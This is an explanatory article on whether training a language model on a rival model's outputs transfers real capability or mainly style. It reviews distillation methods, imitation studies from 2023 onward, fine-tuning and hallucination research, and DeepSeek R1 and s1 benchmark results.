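# Does training on a rival model's outputs transfer real capability or mainly style?

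## How one model is trained on another's outputs

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers of large language models routinely distill their own models, usually to make a small, cheap model behave more like a large one. They also distill other developers' models, since anyone who can pay for a commercial model can save its replies and train on them. The student's test scores often rise, but people disagree about whether it has gained real ability or mostly picked up the teacher's style. The answer affects how far a company can catch up with a leader by copying, and so whether the leader can slow down for safety without losing its lead.

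In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. Before this training, it got 0.76% of them right. Training on questions and answers alone raised its score to 3.43%. Training on solutions with the reasoning written out raised it to 51.75% when the solutions came from Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, 53.57% with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 54.78% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini.

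One interpretation of those numbers is that the model learned to reason about arithmetic, since it went from solving under 1% of problems outside its training set to solving more than half. Another is that it must have already learned the arithmetic from training on a large part of the web, and scored so low because it wasn't laying out its work or wasn't putting answers where the marking program could find them. On this view, it learned only what a solution looks like from the commercial models' outputs.

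The bare-answer result counts against the crudest version of the second view, because those pairs also show the student what an answer looks like, yet they raised its score by less than three points. But writing out the steps could itself be a habit that lets the model use an ability it already had. And on MATH, a harder set of problems, training on bare answers raised the score from 1.01% to 11.25%. Training on worked solutions raised it to between 12.09% and 16.33%, at most about five points more than bare answers did.

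### The stages of training

A developer first pretrains a model on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting its weights (the numbers inside it) to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or produce more questions of the same kind.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The developer collects prompts with good answers and trains the model to predict those answers token by token, counting errors only on the answers. This stage can use a lot of data. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in the Interconnects newsletter by one of the developers of the open model Olmo 3, puts that model's SFT data at 20 billion tokens.

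In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of learning to predict example answers. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use RL heavily for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result.

A developer can copy another model most easily during SFT, because SFT needs answers to train on and a stronger model can write them. This is called imitation training when the stronger model belongs to another company and the developer has only the text it produces.

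### Matching probabilities, or predicting text

The word distillation comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who meant something narrower. A neural network that chooses among options first computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each one, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution, giving more probability to the unlikely options. Hinton and his co-authors trained the student to reproduce this whole distribution, not just the teacher's top choice, because the probabilities of wrong answers also carry information. For example, a picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far larger one than of being mistaken for a carrot. A student trained on both probabilities learns something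 about which categories the teacher treats as similar.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested this method on handwritten digits. A large network, the teacher, made 67 errors on the test set. A small network, the student, made 146 when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when it also had to match the teacher's probabilities. The student was then trained with every 3 removed from its material. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, after a correction to one setting that had made it answer "3" too rarely. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the teacher assigned to images of other digits, which is a transfer of capability rather than style.

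A language model makes such a choice at every token, so the loss, the quantity that training tries to shrink, adds up over the text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}(\theta) = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

$x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the text so far, $q$ is the teacher's distribution over the entire vocabulary, and $p_\theta$ is the student's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical.

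An outside customer normally cannot compute this. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) lists what stays out of reach: the teacher's weights, logits, internal states and training data. What comes back is a reply. The student can only learn to predict it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim q(\cdot \mid x)$$

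*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the first formula reduces to this loss when the teacher's distribution puts probability 1 on the token it happened to produce and 0 on every other token. This is also exactly the loss used in ordinary SFT. People now call both procedures "distillation", and nearly every dispute about rival laboratories concerns the second.

The teacher's text doesn't show how confident the teacher was in each word. Suppose that, halfway through a problem, the teacher gives 70% probability to "multiply" and 25% to "add". A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities gets both figures, but one trained on the written reply gets only the word "multiply", which would look the same if the teacher had been certain.

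In principle, a customer can recover the teacher's probabilities by asking the same question many times, because the frequencies of the replies approach them. Averaged over enough replies, the loss from training on text is lowest for a student that matches the teacher exactly, just as it is when training on the probabilities themselves. But collecting enough replies to measure rare alternatives is extremely expensive. Hinton's paper "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" gives the example of a handwritten 2 that has a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3. A customer would need about a million replies to see that answer once.

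*Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016), which introduced training on the teacher's text alone, found that losing the teacher's probabilities mattered less than one might expect. Kim and Rush trained small translation models on one translation per sentence, the best that a search through the teacher's options could find. On average, the teacher assigned its most likely translation only 1.3% of the total probability for English to German and 2.3% for Thai to English. Yet on English to German, students trained on these translations beat students trained to match the teacher's probabilities word by word, and on Thai to English they did about as well. Translation is a forgiving case because a sentence has many acceptable translations, and the student may need only one good one.

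### What a developer can collect

Final answers are the simplest outputs to train on, but on GSM8K, training on them alone was nearly useless. Reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its final answer, also give the student each intermediate step to predict. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (Ghita, Desai and Boier, 2026) compared the two while shrinking an open model into a classifier of financial headlines. Training with traces needed less data and restored general knowledge that the shrinking had erased. Training on the final labels alone did not restore that knowledge, and in some cases erased more of it.

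Several providers now hide their models' raw reasoning traces or return a shorter summary, partly to make copying harder. Allouah and colleagues found that training on summaries still improved their student model, though by less than training on full traces would.

Records of tool use also show the actions a model takes. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) studies models that operate a web browser. Each step in its records contains free-form reasoning, a numbered plan, the current place in that plan, notes to remember and a single command, such as clicking a button. When a student model was trained on the commands alone, about 62% of its runs ended stuck in a loop, compared with fewer than 20% when the training text also included the reasoning, plan and notes.

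The teacher can also mark the student's work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese laboratories of covert copying, describes requests that had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that its grades could steer another model's RL. A later document, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), adds requests to write training tasks and to filter training data. Grades work differently from everything above. The student writes its own attempts, and the teacher only decides which of them become more likely, so no phrase of the teacher's has to enter the student at all. (A grader may still prefer answers that sound like its own.)

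### Telling style from capability

Here, style means the features of an answer that can change without affecting whether it is correct, such as tone, layout, length and confidence. Capability means getting tasks right, including tasks unlike the training examples, since a student model could get familiar tasks right by memorising answers. The natural check is a held-out test, which uses questions, and preferably types of task, that did not appear in training and scores answers only on whether they are correct.

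Many popular tests do not separate capability from style. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, only on text from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. The student scored comparably to its teacher on a test of everyday chat, but another language model, GPT-4o, graded the replies. Such a grader may reward a reply for being correct or for being fluent and well organised, and the score does not show which.

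The definitions also clarify the disagreement over GSM8K. If a student model solves problems only when it writes out its steps, the steps are not style, because removing them changes whether the answer is right. The second observer can still argue that the student already had the ability and only learned to use it consistently. That claim needs different evidence from the claim that the student learned to sound clever.

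The training text contains both style and capability. Ishmam and Marino distinguish the teacher's decisions (which button to click, what to answer) from its wording, and they measured which parts of the text account for the training loss. The teacher's corrections were several times more surprising to the student model than the student's own text, mostly because of the reasoning in them. The commands that fixed the mistakes made up only a few percent of the loss. Plain SFT therefore mostly trains the student on how the teacher writes, although some of the surprising text is real reasoning and not just phrasing.

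To fix this, they had the teacher write its corrections in the student's own style, and they gave more weight to the sentences that made the right command more likely. Students trained this way scored roughly 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points higher than students trained with the other methods they tried. Because the two changes were made together, the whole gain can't be attributed to the familiar wording. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the teacher's style is what helps the student.

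To compare students across tests, researchers ask how much of the distance to the teacher a student has covered:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{base}}{\text{teacher} - \text{base}}$$

A gap recovered of 0% means the student made no progress towards the teacher's score, 100% means it matched the teacher, and anything higher means it overtook the teacher. In another GSM8K experiment by Allouah and his co-authors, the teacher scored 87.22%, the trained student 58.01% and the untrained student 0.76%, so the gap recovered is (58.01 − 0.76) / (87.22 − 0.76), or about 66%.

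A single score for a whole model can hide large differences between skills. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) trained a very small model to summarise news articles as a larger one did. The small model closed 92% of the gap between its base version and its teacher on whether the summary had a suitable length, but only 12% on whether the summary was faithful to the article. This is a clear split between style and capability, but it comes from only 93 test articles, with AI models as judges. Chaganti also warns that these percentages become unstable when teacher and base score nearly the same, because the gap they are divided by is then close to zero.

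The base score deserves the most suspicion, because a low one inflates the share of the gap that the student appears to recover. If a better prompt had raised the untrained Llama model's score from 0.76% to 30%, the same student, with the same final score, would have recovered 49% of the gap instead of 66%. A similar problem affects a hobbyist's model card, barozp's *Qwen3.8 27B Opus Distill FP8*, which reports that training on outputs of Anthropic's Claude Opus raised a Qwen model's score by 26 points on GPQA, a test of hard science questions. But barozp tested both versions with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which left the original near the 25% expected from random guessing. Qwen's developers report 89.2% for the original with reasoning switched on. The card warns that the two set-ups differ in other ways too, but a 26-point gain over a model tested without reasoning is weak evidence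 of new ability.

### Why copy at all

The obvious reasons to train on another model's outputs are to save money and time. Ishmam and Marino's procedure sent the teacher at least 26.3 million tokens of prompts, and each round of fine-tuning took one hour on one graphics processor. The finished student was also about twice as fast per step as its teacher. Anthropic says copying can deliver capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of independent development. It has an interest in saying so because it sells the model that others are copying, but it also notes that distillation is a normal and legitimate method that leading laboratories use on their own models.

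The less obvious reason to train on a rival's outputs is access to computing power. Producing good training data takes a great many processors, and Interconnects describes using a rival's model as a way to rent them. A laboratory that cannot buy enough chips, or does not want to commit to a large cluster, can pay per request for text generated on someone else's chips. This appeals most to developers that have money but not enough chips, such as several Chinese laboratories under American export controls.

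Training on another model's outputs does not fully replace a developer's own research and computing. Interconnects notes that replies from a strong teacher sometimes make a student worse, and that working out why takes substantial research. Reinforcement learning (RL) also requires attempts generated by the student itself, which a developer cannot buy from another company's model. Generating them accounts for most of the computing in that stage.

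## The case that imitation copies mainly style

In March 2023, two groups of academics built chatbots that resembled ChatGPT for a few hundred dollars each. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a Meta base model with 7 billion parameters (weights), on 52,000 answers written by an OpenAI model. They reported that the result behaved much like OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and cost under $600 to reproduce. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) described a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. Training it cost about $300, and GPT-4, acting as judge, rated its quality at more than 90% of ChatGPT's, though a footnote called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

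Many people in the industry took such results to mean that closed models would soon have no advantage over open ones. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at UC Berkeley tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Their 2024 revision, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, added a mathematics test and a summarisation task. The paper is still the strongest single piece of evidence that imitation copies mainly style.

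### Copying ChatGPT across the board

The Berkeley group collected ChatGPT's replies from the web for free: about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT (the site Vicuna also used), 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. The requests covered many tasks, including coding, brainstorming and general questions. The group trained student models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of this data.

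In a blind test, about 70 crowd workers compared the students' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts that were not in the training data. They rated about 70% of the best student's replies as good as ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends but favored ChatGPT somewhat more. The researchers write that the quality surprised them at first.

The students did no better than their base models on any of four standard benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), HumanEval (short programming tasks), Natural Questions (factual questions) and GSM8K. They did worse on some. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA answered 20% of Natural Questions correctly before imitation training and 15% after. The 7-billion-parameter model fell from 17% to 10%. ChatGPT scored 31%, so the larger student's gap recovered was (15 − 20) / (31 − 20), or about −45%.

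As the imitation training set grew towards 150 million tokens, the crowd workers' ratings levelled off and the benchmark scores stayed flat or fell. Starting from a larger base model raised both. But the smallest base model was GPT-2, from 2019, and the other two were LLaMA models from 2023, so this comparison mixes size with better pretraining. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledge that they use size as a stand-in for base model quality, and their conclusion is about quality. They argue that ChatGPT had gained far more knowledge and skill from the web than LLaMA, and that nobody should expect a dataset perhaps a thousandth the size of the pretraining data to make up the difference.

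The preprint's abstract concluded that "model imitation is a false promise". The abstract of the 2024 version is more moderate. It says that imitation is useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic replies, but that adding more imitation data cannot close the gap in capability.

### Why the raters were misled

The student models had become very good at sounding like ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues measured the resemblance on several features and, to get a rough upper limit, compared two ChatGPT replies to the same prompt.

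| Feature of the reply | Base LLaMA | Student, 20M tokens | Student, 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a list when ChatGPT's does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Contains a summary paragraph when ChatGPT's does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in words with ChatGPT's reply | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length with ChatGPT's reply | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
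| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The student closed 97% of the gap with the rival model in its use of lists. It fully matched the rival's authoritative tone after 20 million tokens of training, but its factual accuracy never rose.

In one of the paper's examples, ChatGPT and the student both answered a question about how "actor-critic" methods improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. REINFORCE makes an action more or less likely according to the reward that followed it, which is a noisy signal. Actor-critic methods add a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect, and judge each action against that estimate. ChatGPT explained this mostly correctly. The student's answer had the same structure, with an opening overview, a list of differences and a closing paragraph that began with "Overall". But in the first item of its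 list, the student wrote that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action. Standard REINFORCE has no critic, and adding one is the improvement it was supposed to explain. The researchers judged the student's answer completely inaccurate.

A crowd worker who has never studied reinforcement learning can't easily see this. Checking the answer takes expertise or time, and the layout and confident tone make a check seem unnecessary. The researchers had also removed coding prompts from the comparison, because crowd workers can't review code reliably. This was reasonable, but it probably made the student models look better, since they were far behind in coding, where mistakes are easy to expose by running the program.

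### Copying one task at a time

Imitation worked much better when the researchers aimed it at a single task. For Natural Questions, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of the test. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20% to 27%, closing 64% of the gap to ChatGPT. The smaller LLaMA model's score rose from 17% to 22%, closing 36% of the gap.

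The gain was similar in summarisation. Students trained on ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 passages were tested on news articles, and each summary was scored by the words it shared with a reference summary. The larger student's score rose from 27.3 to 33.6, half of the way to ChatGPT's 39.9. Training it on the general mix of chat data had also raised its score, to 30.7. For the smaller student, the general mix did almost as well as the targeted data, at 28.7 against 29.2. Broad imitation therefore wasn't useless on every test, although a score based on shared words can rise just because a summary is closer to the expected length and phrasing.

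These results limit the claim that imitation transfers only style, but the Natural Questions gain is weaker evidence against it than it appears. Six thousand question-and-answer pairs can contain only a small fraction of the facts the test covers, so the student probably didn't learn most of its new correct answers from ChatGPT. More likely, LLaMA already had the facts, and training on short, direct answers made it better at producing them. Training on long conversational replies may have had the opposite effect, which would help explain the falling scores. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that chat-style training conflicts with the benchmarks.

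### Does fine-tuning only choose a manner of answering?

This explanation fits a broader theory of fine-tuning, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and the later training that turns it into an assistant teaches it which formats to use with people. If that is right, a student model can learn very little from a rival's outputs beyond a manner of answering, and a small number of good examples from any source should teach that just as well.

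Researchers created LIMA by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples. Most came from forums and how-to articles, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. They also trained the same base model on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and human raters preferred LIMA's replies to that model's more often than the reverse. Raters judged LIMA's replies equal to or better than those of GPT-4, the best model at the time, in 43% of cases. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the quality of replies, as graded by ChatGPT, plateaued even with up to 16 times as much data of the same kind.

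LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no dialogues, and the model failed in 15 of 42 conversational turns. After training with 30 added dialogues, it failed in 1 of 46. Thirty examples are too few to teach a model to converse from scratch, so the base model must have had most of that ability already.

But nearly all of LIMA's evidence consists of preferences and grades, and the Berkeley study shows how badly these can mislead. LIMA establishes that a thousand examples are enough to make a strong base model give replies that people like, but not that further training adds no capability. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly objects that the early studies showed superficial methods produce some of the gains from alignment but didn't measure how much.

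Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned the hypothesis into something measurable. They ask how much information one must add to a given model to reach a given score:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

$T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score and $\theta$ is the model's weights. $P$ is a program that can use the model, and its length includes any prompt, training examples or weight changes it contains. The hypothesis is then that, for many hard tasks, a short program is enough once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the exact minimum length, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on it.

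Some of these programs were tiny. The pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A program that size holds about as much data as a short paragraph of plain text, which is too little to contain a course in arithmetic. A large jump in a test score after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the student has learned anything new.

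The same study also counts against the strongest form of the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could get no more than 58.4% on GSM8K from the pretrained version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, but reached 82.8% when they started from the version that had completed all of its developers' later training. Some of the difference may come from familiarity, because the later training included GSM8K's practice questions, but a 24-point gap is hard to attribute to format.

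### Learning to make things up

Another argument is that imitation can make a student model worse. Gao (2021) argues in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* that a model that imitates someone who knows more than it does learns to guess the missing information and then act as confidently as if it had seen it.

John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, applied this to chatbots in an April 2023 lecture at Berkeley, which Berkeley News published as *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. In his example, reported by The Decoder, the training data asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the answer "Solo". If the base model learned that fact in pretraining, the example trains it to output facts it has learned. If it didn't, the example still rewards it for giving a title confidently, without any basis for the answer. Many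 such examples train the model to give plausible answers whether or not it has learned the facts. Schulman predicted that this would happen to models trained by the Alpaca recipe, because a small model has learned fewer facts than the large one whose answers it copies.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) restated the argument step by step and added that the opposite error can also occur. If the teacher declines a question that the student could have answered, the student learns to decline it too. He limited the argument to questions that a model must answer from memory, which excludes tasks such as summarising a text that the user supplies or writing a story.

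A more capable teacher model may be worse to imitate, because more of its answers will contain facts that the student lacks. Gudibande and colleagues accept this and suggest that developers may therefore want to avoid imitating stronger models.

In 2023 this was mostly a conjecture. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran a controlled test with PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google. They put each question to the model many times and counted a fact as unknown if it never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned it on sets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on other questions closely followed a simple formula:

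$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

$|D|$ is the number of training examples, and the two $N$s count how many known and unknown ones the model has learned so far. Each unknown fact it learned hurt performance slightly more than a known one helped. After long training on only unknown facts, the model correctly answered just 55.8% of the test questions it had reliably got right before. But when the researchers stopped training at the best point, the unknown examples did almost no damage, because the model had hardly begun to learn them. Gudibande and colleagues trained on their data for only one pass, so this effect may not explain much of their student models' decline.

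Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) confirmed this harm but disputed its cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. Learning new facts lowered their model's accuracy on old ones by about 15 percentage points. If the model were just picking up a habit of answering without knowledge, any unknown fact should do the same damage. To test this, the researchers taught it up to a million invented facts about places, which had either realistic names, such as "Bergadena", or random codes. A million facts with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while facts with codes lowered it by at most 4, however many it learned. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly overwrite old facts about similar things.

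They also trained a small Qwen model on 15,000 of Alpaca's own examples. Its accuracy on facts it had already learned fell 7.4 points from its peak. The drop was only 1.7 points when the training also kept the model's outputs close to those of an earlier copy of itself, so the damage is largely avoidable.

This doesn't refute Schulman, because Kaplan and colleagues counted only questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning. His main worry was what a model does when it has never known the answer. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested something closer to that. They broke the answers in a training set into single claims and asked the base model, Qwen3-4B, about each one to see which it knew. They then made three versions of the data in which the model knew all, half or none of the factual claims, keeping the prompts and the 302 refusals the same.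 They asked the students trained on each version for biographies of 500 people.

The student trained only on known claims declined 214 of the 500 requests, the one trained on half-and-half data declined 13, and the one trained only on unknown claims declined 4. An automatic check against Wikipedia supported 51.8%, 39.5% and 39.1% of their claims, respectively. This is close to what Schulman predicted. All three students were trained on the same number of refusals, but those whose training data also contained confident statements of unknown facts almost never refused. These results fit an earlier finding, described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), that a fine-tuned model's replies to unfamiliar questions resemble the training answers that were unfamiliar to it.

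The student that refused most often also gave the fewest correct facts, 2,679 compared with 4,268 for the half-and-half version. A developer who cares more about coverage than reliability might reasonably choose the student that guesses instead of refusing.

### How much depends on the conditions of 2023

Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley studied 2023 models trained on finished replies, some only a few words long and none with a separate reasoning trace. The models' flat results in mathematics and programming depend heavily on this training data, and the experiments can't show what training on traces would have added.

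The finding that more data doesn't help also applies only to more chat data of the same kind, up to 150 million tokens. Olmo 3's developers used more than 130 times as many tokens in supervised fine-tuning. Gudibande and colleagues left open whether a far larger and more varied dataset would work, and noted that a developer could also choose its questions more cleverly or use the teacher model to guide reinforcement learning.

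The argument about fabrication depends more on where training stops than on the date, since Becker and colleagues found the effect in a base model from 2025. They also tested three successive versions of Olmo 3 7B. After supervised fine-tuning, the model declined to write 9 of the 500 biographies, and 30.7% of its claims passed the check. After two further stages, the last of them reinforcement learning, it declined 229, and 51.8% of its claims passed. Many imitation models of 2023, including Alpaca, stopped at supervised fine-tuning, so they missed the later training that might have reduced fabrication. The argument also concerns recalled facts, whereas a student model that copies a method for solving equations can carry out the steps itself without having stored the answer.

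The conclusion that matters most for rival laboratories is how important the base model is. The 2023 comparison was between very unequal models, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues expected a company with a large lead in pretraining to be fairly safe from imitation. But they also wrote that if two groups have equally capable base models, one can easily copy the other's behaviour and avoid the cost of collecting fine-tuning data. A laboratory that pretrains its own large models is much closer to that situation than the Alpaca team was.

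## The case that imitation transfers real ability

The students in the Berkeley study learned from finished replies, and the people who rated their answers could not easily check whether they were correct. Later researchers trained students on long worked solutions and tested them on problems with a single right answer, most often from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. AIME has 30 problems a year, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program compares the student's number with the correct one, so a confident tone or tidy layout doesn't raise the score, and a random guess is right about once in a thousand tries.

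### From answers to explanations

Microsoft's Orca, from June 2023, was a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on about six million replies in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 explained how they reached their answers. The Berkeley group's larger student started from a LLaMA model of the same size. On Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca more than doubled Vicuna's score and roughly matched ChatGPT, though it stayed well behind GPT-4. The explanations may have improved Orca's results, but it also had far more training examples than the Berkeley students, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

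### DeepSeek's students

In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning (RL) to write long reasoning traces before answering. DeepSeek described it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which *Nature* later published. The laboratory also used R1 to generate about 800,000 training examples and trained six smaller open models on them, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. It used only supervised fine-tuning for these models, although it expected that adding RL would raise their scores substantially.

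| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
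| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen 32B trained by RL instead | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Teacher, R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests, but it was far behind on science and programming.

The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek's two versions of Qwen 32B. DeepSeek trained one by RL for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems, and it scored 47.0% on AIME. The other was distilled from R1 and scored 72.6%. Because both started from the same base model, a difference in pretraining can't explain the gap, though it could in the Berkeley group's comparison of LLaMA with ChatGPT. However, the two versions did not get equal training compute, and the comparison leaves out the compute DeepSeek had already used to train R1.

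Calculating the gap recovered also requires the untrained base model's score, which Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured at 16.8% on AIME 2024 in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*. They gave the model plain questions with no special prompt, which worked clearly better than the alternatives they tried, so a badly chosen prompt probably didn't lower the score. Distillation therefore recovered (72.6 − 16.8) / (79.8 − 16.8), or about 89%, of the gap, compared with 48% for RL. These figures are approximate because the two teams' test settings may have differed, but they are far above the −45% for the Berkeley group's larger student on Natural Questions.

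DeepSeek trained other companies' open models on outputs from its own model, R1, so its experiment did not test imitation of a rival. It had R1's full reasoning and could decide which examples to keep. The results therefore show how much a student can learn from good reasoning traces, which may be more than a rival can learn from the outputs a commercial provider chooses to return.

### How large was the gain?

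A 2026 Economist article, republished by Hindustan Times, illustrated the value of distillation with a small model that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples. The model's score on "a popular mathematics test" rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. The article credits a study in the July 2026 *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* but doesn't name it.

The most likely candidate is *Concise Math Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Distillation* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which compares its own students with models trained on 800,000 long traces, but the match is uncertain. In the main results of its preprint, *Concise Reasoning, Big Gains* (2025), DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scores 55.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 10.0% for its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

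Other researchers have tested the same two models on the same exam. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reported scores of 20.7% for the base model and 52.3% for the student, with margins of error of about 4 and 6 points. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reported 1.9% and 46.5%. Across the three tests, the student's score varies by 9 points and the base model's by almost 19. Base models' scores depend heavily on how a question is presented, so any single before-and-after figure is unreliable. But the smallest of the three gains is 31.6 points, very close to The Economist's 31.2.

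Memorisation could explain some of this, because the 2024 problems were on the web well before DeepSeek released its students. It can't explain the student's score on AIME 2026, which took place more than a year after the release. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* reports 43.1% for the student on that exam and 0.2% for the base. The base figure is probably too low, for the reason just given. The student solved the new problems nearly as often as the old ones, so its score is hard to dismiss. This is a held-out test only in the narrower sense, because the questions were new but much of the training had covered contest mathematics.

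### Copying another organisation's model

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a true case of imitation training. The team collected reasoning traces for about 59,000 questions from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, whose reasoning was visible to users at the time, and kept only 1,000, chosen for quality, difficulty and variety. They used these to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model that Alibaba had already post-trained.

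The student scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, 93.0% on MATH-500 and 59.6% on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first commercial reasoning models, scored 44.6% on the same AIME. Published AIME scores for the student's starting model range from 13.3% to 26.7%, so the gain was between 30 and 43 points.

The traces averaged about 5,000 tokens, so the whole training set was roughly 5 million tokens. The Berkeley group had used up to 150 million tokens of chat without raising its student models' mathematics scores. The base models differ too much for a clean comparison, but the 2023 student models clearly didn't lack data.

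The 56.7% warrants some caution because part of it comes from extra computing at test time. The s1 team sometimes added the word "Wait" when the student was about to stop, which made it reason for longer. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reported only 36.7% on AIME for a model of the same size trained on the same 1,000 traces. Scores also vary widely from run to run, and with 30 problems, each one is worth 3.3 points.

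The same source also shows the limits of training on a thousand traces. Students with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters scored 6.7% on AIME after this training, while a 7-billion-parameter student scored 10.0% and a 14-billion-parameter one 23.3%. DeepSeek's students of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained on 800,000 examples, scored between 36.7% and 58.6% on the same test. The larger s1-style students came close to DeepSeek's on easier questions. A small set of traces therefore seems to be enough only when the base model is already strong, so the traces may mostly bring out ability the model already had.

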